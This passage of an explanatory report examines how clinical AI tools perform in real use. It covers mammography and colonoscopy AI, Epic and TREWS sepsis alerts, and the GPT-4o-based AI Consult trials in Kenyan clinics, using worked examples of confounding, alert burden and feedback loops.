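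MASAI also allows a rare comparison with an earlier offline forecast from the same part of Sweden. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the previous screening mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer. They counted a cancer as avoidable only if the AI gave the top score and marked the right place, and two radiologists looking back could see at least slight signs of it. By this standard, 19% were avoidable. A simpler replay would have counted every top score as a cancer caught, which on the Norwegian mammograms would have meant 45% of interval cancers.

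The trial estimated a 12% reduction, with a range that comfortably includes 19% but excludes 45%. Lång and colleagues probably came closer because they asked what a radiologist could have done with the AI's output. Their forecast still matches the trial only loosely, because the range also includes no reduction and because MASAI removed the second reader for most women, which they had not considered.

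### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous polyp. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points.

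In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors perform without the software once they are used to having it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that used it on some days and not on others. The team compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

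| Period | AI during the examination | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | no | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| After AI arrived | no | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| After AI arrived | yes | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

If the drop of six points is a response to the AI, a trial that compares AI days with AI-free days has a misleading control group. Here, such a trial would show a gain of 2.9 points from the AI, although doctors using it found adenomas in fewer patients than before its introduction. In the hospital example's terms, the tool would have lowered c, the number of cases people catch unaided, and the trial would use the lower c as its baseline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the benefit reported in earlier randomised trials. Many observational studies have found no such benefit.

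The evidence for this is weak, however, because much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. He adds that busier or more tired doctors may find fewer polyps. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

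The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between patients. They also acknowledge that the largest declines, which occurred at the centres with the highest initial rates, may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and these are the adenomas that matter most for cancer risk.

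The 25.3% detection rate on AI days is also hard to interpret. If the AI helped and doctors searched less carefully only when it was off, detection on AI days should have been higher than the original 28.4%. Doctors may have searched less carefully on all days, and the AI may have made up for only part of the loss. The new patients or the heavier workload may also have lowered detection on all days. The differences between the 25.3% and the other two rates could also be due to chance.

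Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill in a Norwegian trial of 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the final rate was no better than the first after adjustment for differences between patients.

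Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors kept using AI for some examinations and their detection rate without it did not fall. But that study lasted three years, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss.

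How much a loss would matter depends on how a clinic uses the software. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, such as inspecting hidden areas of the bowel. They consider this safe as long as doctors can still cope when the AI fails, and recommend regular practice with it switched off. For a clinic that always leaves the AI on, the important comparison is between performance with it (25.3% in Poland) and performance before it was introduced (28.4%).

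In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions. In the paper itself, they call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without. If the AI's effect outlasts its use, such a trial could have the same problem as the Polish control group. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning whole clinics to have AI or not, and by recording every doctor's detection rate before the first clinic starts using AI.

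## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals run software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One of the most widely used models was poor at ranking patients by risk when outsiders tested it. Its replacement does much better, but still raises more than 20 alerts for every case that is about to begin. In randomised trials, sepsis alerts have sped up treatment a little, with mixed results for survival. Hospitals also struggle to check such a tool once it is in use, because when staff act on its alerts, their actions affect the records that would show whether it was right.

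### Scoring a model on old records

A sepsis model turns a patient's pulse, laboratory results and other data into a risk score. Researchers test it on records of past hospital stays by comparing the scores with which patients later developed sepsis. They most often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

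An alert also needs a threshold, the score at which the software warns staff. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases flagged, but causes more false alarms. Researchers often report the burden of false alarms as the number of alerts staff must check for each true case.

A model with an excellent AUC can still give staff mostly false alarms. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the current model from Epic, which supplies hospitals with record software, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model's AUC was 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, it flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis. But only 18 in every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, so for every 1,000 patients the model flagged 11 with sepsis and 39 without, which means nearly four in five flagged patients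 did not have it. The AUC does not reflect this because it measures how often the model scores a patient with sepsis above one without, regardless of how rare sepsis is.

That calculation also counts each patient only once, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. On a ward of 30 patients, it produces 2,880 scores a day. If 4% of them are false alarms, staff get 115 false alerts a day, or nearly five an hour. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than nine hours.

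The number of alerts per case also depends on how soon sepsis must follow an alert to count. Across four health systems, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within 12 hours. They would have to check only 4 to 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which limits each patient to about three a day but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. They can also grade warnings by urgency, as a traffic-light design in Kenyan clinics does.

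### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospitals and published the results in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the stays. The AUC was 0.63, which the team called "substantially worse" than the figure Epic reported, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

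The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already given most of those patients timely antibiotics. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who received antibiotics late. Staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up. The review *Transforming sepsis management* reports a much higher burden, about 109 alerts per true case, probably because it counts repeated alerts but only the sepsis cases that occurred soon after an alert.

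Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Billing codes don't record the hour sepsis began, so a test based on them can count a score as a correct prediction even if it rose only after doctors had started treatment.

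This matters because the first version used antibiotics as one of its inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises and the software warns of something the doctor already suspects. In the notation used earlier, the model's input record x already contains part of the staff's action a. A replay counts these alerts in the model's favor, although they help no one.

A later Michigan study measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on such clues. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model scored 87% on all the data, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably AUCs, since *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes the model's accuracy before treatment or tests as no better than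 a coin toss. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it combines many small decision trees instead of using one fixed formula, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. It also uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, which requires signs of both infection and organ damage. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

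Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The table shows its results when each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
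| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

On the same visits, the first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site and depends much less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when calculated using only scores from before the first sign of that suspicion.

The alert's sensitivity across all sepsis patients is below 60%, however, because the test excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. The software can't score these patients reliably. They made up 30% of cases at Michigan, so the alert would flag only about 42% of all sepsis patients in time. Each hospital also needs its own test, because a hospital like Michigan that used Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many of the cases that a threshold of 14 would catch.

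### What staff do with the alerts

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. If staff in the hospital example likewise heeded 13% of flags, they would catch 82.3 patients instead of the original 80, a gain of about two rather than the 18 that the replay predicted. The alert would do harm if it made staff even slightly complacent, so that they caught 77 patients on their own instead of 80. Software may have caused similar complacency in cancer screening.

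The 13% acknowledgement rate could reflect alert fatigue or good judgement, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which. If few alerts lead to better treatment, staff may be right to ignore most of them. Fatigue would mean that they also ignore alerts they would have acted on had there been fewer.

Staff who take the right action after an alert might have taken it anyway. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* describes a trial of 1,377 patients whose treatment for suspected sepsis was at risk of falling behind guidelines. The system paged staff with a reminder for about half of the patients, chosen at random. Staff ordered all the recommended care for 29.6% of these patients and for 21.1% of the others. About nine in every 100 pages therefore led to orders that staff would not otherwise have placed, so a hospital that counted every order after a page as a success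 would overstate the benefit more than threefold.

Doctors may also respond less as a shift goes on. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested SHAKED, a tool for emergency doctors built on several large language models. The study covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel emergency units, one with the tool and one working as usual. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. But patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

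The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. If that decline is steady, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift has a chance of about 7% eight hours later. Yesil attributes the overall drop in use to shift fatigue, but tiredness within a shift does not explain a decline over four weeks unless shifts grew longer. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned where the tool was useful. The odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Doctors chose when to open SHAKED, so their neglect of it may differ from their response to alerts that interrupt them.

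### Prompt and late responses to TREWS

The best-known evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. At one hospital, it replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria for inflammation and organ damage, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. TREWS had an AUC of 0.97 in its developers' internal tests and 0.88 in live use. About 27% of its alerts were correct.

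Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

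Nobody randomised how quickly clinicians confirmed the alerts, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, as Freethink points out, an overwhelmed care team might be slow to confirm an alert, and its patients might fare worse with or without the alert. Suppose that confirming an alert has no effect at all:

| | Patients | Confirmed promptly | Mortality | Deaths after prompt confirmation | Deaths after late confirmation |
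|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed shifts | 1,000 | 800 | 10% | 80 | 20 |
| Overwhelmed shifts | 1,000 | 400 | 16% | 64 | 96 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,200 | | 144 | 116 |

Mortality is 12% after prompt confirmation (144 of 1,200) and 14.5% after late confirmation (116 of 800). This relative reduction of 17% is almost as large as the one in the study, even though the alert did nothing. The bias could also make an alert look less effective than it is, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look most ill. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many such differences, but they could adjust only for those in the records.

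The size of the effect is another reason for caution. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. At that rate, an 18.7% reduction would require treating patients about five hours sooner. Prompt confirmation may help in other ways, such as closer monitoring, but differences in the patients or staff probably explain part of the reduction.

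The study also compared two ways of responding to TREWS, rather than hospitals with and without it. Its result is therefore better evidence of the value of a quick response than of how many lives a hospital would save by installing the software. American regulators nevertheless cleared TREWS in 2026, according to epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026).

### Randomised trials of other alerts

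Few studies of sepsis models measure patients' outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of emergency care, found that only three of 11 studies did. The existing randomised trials show modestly faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of 598 emergency patients in which staff saw a sepsis flag and a pharmacist received an automatic message. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 without the alert. The trial cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the pharmacist.

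In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. The model's AUC was 0.93, but staff were already treating most patients quickly, so there was little delay for the alert to reduce.

In the trial of reminder pages, 8.4% of patients in the group with pages died, compared with 8.3% in the group without them. These results don't rule out a benefit. If each hour's delay raises mortality by 4%, getting antibiotics to patients 0.7 hours sooner would lower a death rate of 8.4% by less than a quarter of a percentage point. A trial would need roughly 200,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a difference that small.

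Some trials have found larger effects. The SCREEN trial, summarised by Critical Care Reviews, introduced electronic sepsis screening to hospital wards in random order. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with screening. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review of research related to nursing, includes one randomised study with lower mortality and another with no material effect on sepsis outcomes. The alerts, the usual standard of care and the staff's duties all differed between these trials, so a benefit in one hospital is weak evidence that another would benefit. The University of Maryland's hospitals are running a larger trial, the *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial*. They plan to enrol 150,000 participants and are also testing a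 score for other kinds of deterioration.

### When an alert changes the records

Hospitals often try to monitor an alert by repeating the accuracy test on new records. If the alert works, this can make it look less accurate. Suppose that a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 50 of the flagged patients and 45 of the other 900 would become seriously ill. The hospital switches on the alert, and early treatment prevents serious illness in 40 of the 50, so the new records show serious illness in only 10 of the 100 flagged patients.

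| | Before the alert | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who became seriously ill | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who became seriously ill | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 18% |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.54 |

On the new records, the model appears barely better than chance, although serious illness has fallen from 95 cases to 55. A hospital that relied on the AUC might switch the alert off. Retraining the model on the new records could be just as harmful, because the model would learn to rate patients like those it had flagged as low risk, and the alerts that kept them safe would stop.

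*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reverse can also happen. In its example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so it treats only those with slow-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit.

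Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast tumours survived six months. Under the new rule, 60 and 20 survive. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups. The hospital might take this as proof that the rule works, although 20 more patients have died.

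*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk for ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors withhold ECMO from patients because a model predicts a low chance of survival, those patients may become even less likely to survive. Because no such patients would then receive ECMO, doctors might also not notice when better technology makes it worthwhile for them.

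Calibration does not solve the problem. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual rates, so that 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed anyone's outcome. If its predictions match the rates in both periods, each group of patients must have fared the same in both, so either treatment did not change or the change made no difference. The proof covers a simplified case in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the model divides patients into two groups.

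They suggest that a low AUC, such as the Michigan team found for the first Epic model, could in principle reflect a useful alert. But cases prevented by early treatment are very unlikely to explain all of that result, even if staff there were acting on the scores. If the model had really caught 80% of cases, the 1,709 it missed would be the other 20%. Then 6,836 of the 6,971 flagged would have been true cases, and early treatment would have prevented almost 6,000 of them.

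Alerts can also make a sepsis model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected only if staff order antibiotics and a culture. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the record will show a case of sepsis that the model predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the new version's accuracy. They consider a large effect unlikely because the rate of sepsis stayed about the same at all four sites. However, the rate would also have stayed about the same if the alerts had prevented about as many cases as they added.

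To avoid these problems, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This comparison measures how patients fare rather than how well the model predicts, so it remains valid even if the model changes the records.

### Silent running

Before switching the alerts on, a hospital can run a silent trial, with the model's scores hidden from staff. This can reveal data delays that aren't visible in old records. For example, a blood count may appear in the record for a patient's first hour even if the laboratory reported it later. The trial also shows how many alerts each shift would get and which threshold suits the hospital's patients. Because the hidden scores can't influence treatment, the model can't prevent the cases it predicts or cause the labels used to test it to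 match its predictions.

Another model may still do so. When Wong and colleagues compared the two Epic versions, the first ran silently while the second sent alerts. If those alerts led doctors to order antibiotics and cultures, the records may have favored the second version. The team would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals depended on a working alert. The hospitals had also used the first version's alerts before the switch, so the past records they used to train the second version may already have reflected how staff responded to those alerts.

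Running a system silently cannot show how staff respond to alerts, but it can provide a control group for a trial that does. In the trial of reminder pages, the system generated a page for all 1,377 patients but withheld it for 707. The researchers could therefore compare patients who had triggered the same warning and see how many received the recommended care without a page.

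## An AI safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its AI Consult tool checks clinicians' notes for mistakes during the visit. Since 2024, Penda and outside researchers have audited the tool's advice, run the tool without showing clinicians its advice, given it to half of the clinicians and tested it in a randomised trial. The advice was mostly good, and clinicians who had the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. But in the trial of nearly 10,000 patients, the tool did not detectably reduce treatment failures.

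Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has about three years of training and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one officer says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

### A button that clinicians could skip

In version 1, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button in the patient's electronic record to request feedback. GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, then commented on the notes written so far. Penda's quality team scored this feedback in 100 randomly chosen cases, from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64 cases scored 5, 21 scored 4, 14 scored 3 (neutral), and one had too few notes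 to assess. However, clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct and useful advice.

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. The 47% figure is below Penda's 60%, perhaps because it includes visits for dental care, laboratory tests and other services. Clinicians gave a thumbs up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, but many did not ask for feedback when a case looked familiar, so a request button does little to help clinicians who are confident but wrong.

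An independent review was less favourable than Penda's audit. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians assessed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button. They judged that 99% of the responses matched local guidelines, but that 7.8% contained potentially harmful advice, such as an unsuitable drug. Penda's team had found no unsafe advice in 99 cases. If 7.8% of those responses had been harmful, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. Reviewers can disagree about harm, and one physician accounted for 10 of the 37 cases with major concerns.

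In 62% of these visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool. They followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Automation bias could explain this gap, but part of it may reflect a reluctance to revise decisions. When the researchers rechecked the cases with major concerns, most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could follow such advice without changing their notes, whereas following good advice usually required a change.

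### Checking every visit in the background

Version 2, from January 2025, does not wait for a request. Whenever a clinician fills in a part of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns one of three results:

- Green means no concerns, and a check mark appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
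- Red means a serious safety concern. The clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can still keep the original decision.

Penda tested the timing of the checks with clinicians. At first, a check ran when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Running a check each time the clinician moved on from a part of the record solved this but created a loop. Closing a red pop-up counted as moving on, so it triggered another check and sometimes another pop-up. Engineers removed that trigger.

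The team set the thresholds by giving the model examples of notes that should get each colour. Notes with missing vital signs, such as pulse, triggered a red alert. Early versions also raised red alerts for many missing details of patient history, and Penda relaxed this rule to avoid alert fatigue. Testing also led Penda to add the green check mark, because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

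In ordinary use, the responses became too slow to be useful when many clinicians worked at once. Penda's staff discovered this by watching clinicians at work, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Testing on stored notes would not have revealed the delays, because late responses would have scored as highly as fast ones.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran silently. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and rated them for errors. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians, and employs several of the paper's authors.

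In the first month, clinicians with the tool ended almost as many visits with an unresolved red alert as the silent group did. From March, Penda got respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached individual clinicians and showed them how their share of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the silent group.

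The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians made with the tool than without it, in relative terms.

| Type of error | First month, rated by physicians | From March, rated by physicians | From March, rated by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% | 47% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 19% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 22% |

From March, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors fell from about 57% to 49%. The larger effect from March suggests that encouragement mattered, but Penda had also fixed the slow responses and adjusted the thresholds during the first month.

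Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% in the silent group. A replay of old notes would not show this benefit because the clinicians' initial mistakes in those notes can't change.

Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a red alert, especially once Penda was comparing their results. By the end of the study, their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the silent group. The physicians judged care from these notes, so they could not always tell whether an examination was better or just described more fully.

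### A language model as the grader

Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, rate the visits. Its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may have rated the notes of clinicians with the tool higher for reasons unrelated to the quality of care, because those clinicians had already revised their notes in response to a similar model.

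They also point out that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians more often than physicians agreed with each other. For history-taking, its ratings were within one point of a physician's in 87% of cases, compared with 78% for two physicians. But a grader can agree with physicians almost all the time and still exaggerate the effect of a tool. Suppose physicians find errors in 57 of 100 visits without the tool and 50 of 100 visits with it, a reduction of 12%. A model gives the same verdicts except on five visits with the tool, where the notes look good and it misses the error. It agrees with the physicians on 195 of 200 visits, but its verdicts show a reduction of 21%, from 57 errors to 45. Testers who use a language model as a grader therefore need to check its agreement with people separately in each group.

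### What happened to the patients

Korom and colleagues found no clear difference in how patients fared. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Two deaths during the study show that a correct alert does not always prevent harm. The tool generated several red alerts for a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, but the clinician was in the silent group and could not see them. It also generated red alerts recommending oxygen for an infant with fever and low oxygen. That clinician had the tool but may not have seen the alerts, because the pop-ups were unreliable at that early stage. A replay that assumed clinicians followed every correct alert would count both deaths as prevented.

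A separate trial was designed to measure outcomes in a larger group. When the trial launched, its nonprofit sponsor, PATH (2025), noted that earlier trials of such tools had mostly used simulated or past cases. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without version 2. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Clinicians received no extra incentives to follow the tool's advice.

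The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group.

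### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw figures slightly favor working without the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher (0.55 to 1.08), so the trial does not show that the tool made a difference.

The two results can point in opposite directions because the trial randomised clinicians, who saw different numbers of patients at different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics for reasons unrelated to the tool, the group with more patients at those clinics will look worse.

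In this invented example, the tool reduces failures by a quarter at both clinics:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool looks harmful in the total only because most of the patients treated with it were at the clinic with sicker patients. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this problem. The same problem can occur with individual clinicians, since some have sicker patients or get worse results whether or not they have the tool.

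The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but a few clinicians with unusual results could shift it, because the trial recorded only 196 failures, or about two per clinician. The estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which is less impressive than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Michigan Public reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" and added that it was not statistically significant. Readers could not tell from this that the group with the tool had more failures.

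### Good advice, partly followed

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated about 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

These figures put adherence at 19.5%, or 76.8% if partly followed advice counts. In the hospital example, where the alert flags 90% of the patients staff miss, the lower rate would raise the number caught from 80 to 83.5, and the higher rate would raise it to 93.8. The value of a partial response depends on which part the clinician followed, since adding a missing detail to the notes does little for a patient who is still prescribed the wrong drug.

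With sepsis alerts, a low response rate could mean fatigue or good judgement. Here, the panel assessed the responses directly and considered 71.6% of them unjustified. Since clinicians ignored only 23.2% of the alerts, the panel must also have objected to many of the partial responses. However, the panel relied on the written record, and clinicians may have had good reasons that they didn't write down.

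The trial tested GPT-4o, and newer models would probably give better advice. But if 92% of red alerts are already appropriate, clinics may gain more from getting clinicians to act on them than from improving the advice. Better advice could still help in visits where the tool missed a problem and raised no alert, but this review did not cover those visits.

### Better decisions and better outcomes

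The tool may have improved the notes in the trial without improving care. Clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record, so a more complete treatment plan does not prove that the patient was treated differently. Several direct measures of care did not improve. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5% without it. Both differences could be due to chance. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which suggests that some prescriptions changed, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

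The other reading is that care improved but the trial was too small to detect the benefit. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care clear up on their own. Better decisions may therefore make only a small difference to outcomes. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

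The two studies' results make this number plausible. Physicians in Korom and colleagues' study found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, but treatment failed for only 2% of the trial's control group, so most errors did not lead to a failure that the trial could record. If every failure results from a treatment error, and the errors the tool prevents are as dangerous as the others, then preventing 13% of errors would also prevent 13% of failures, lowering the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Under the trial's own planning assumptions, detecting that difference would take roughly 130,000 patients.

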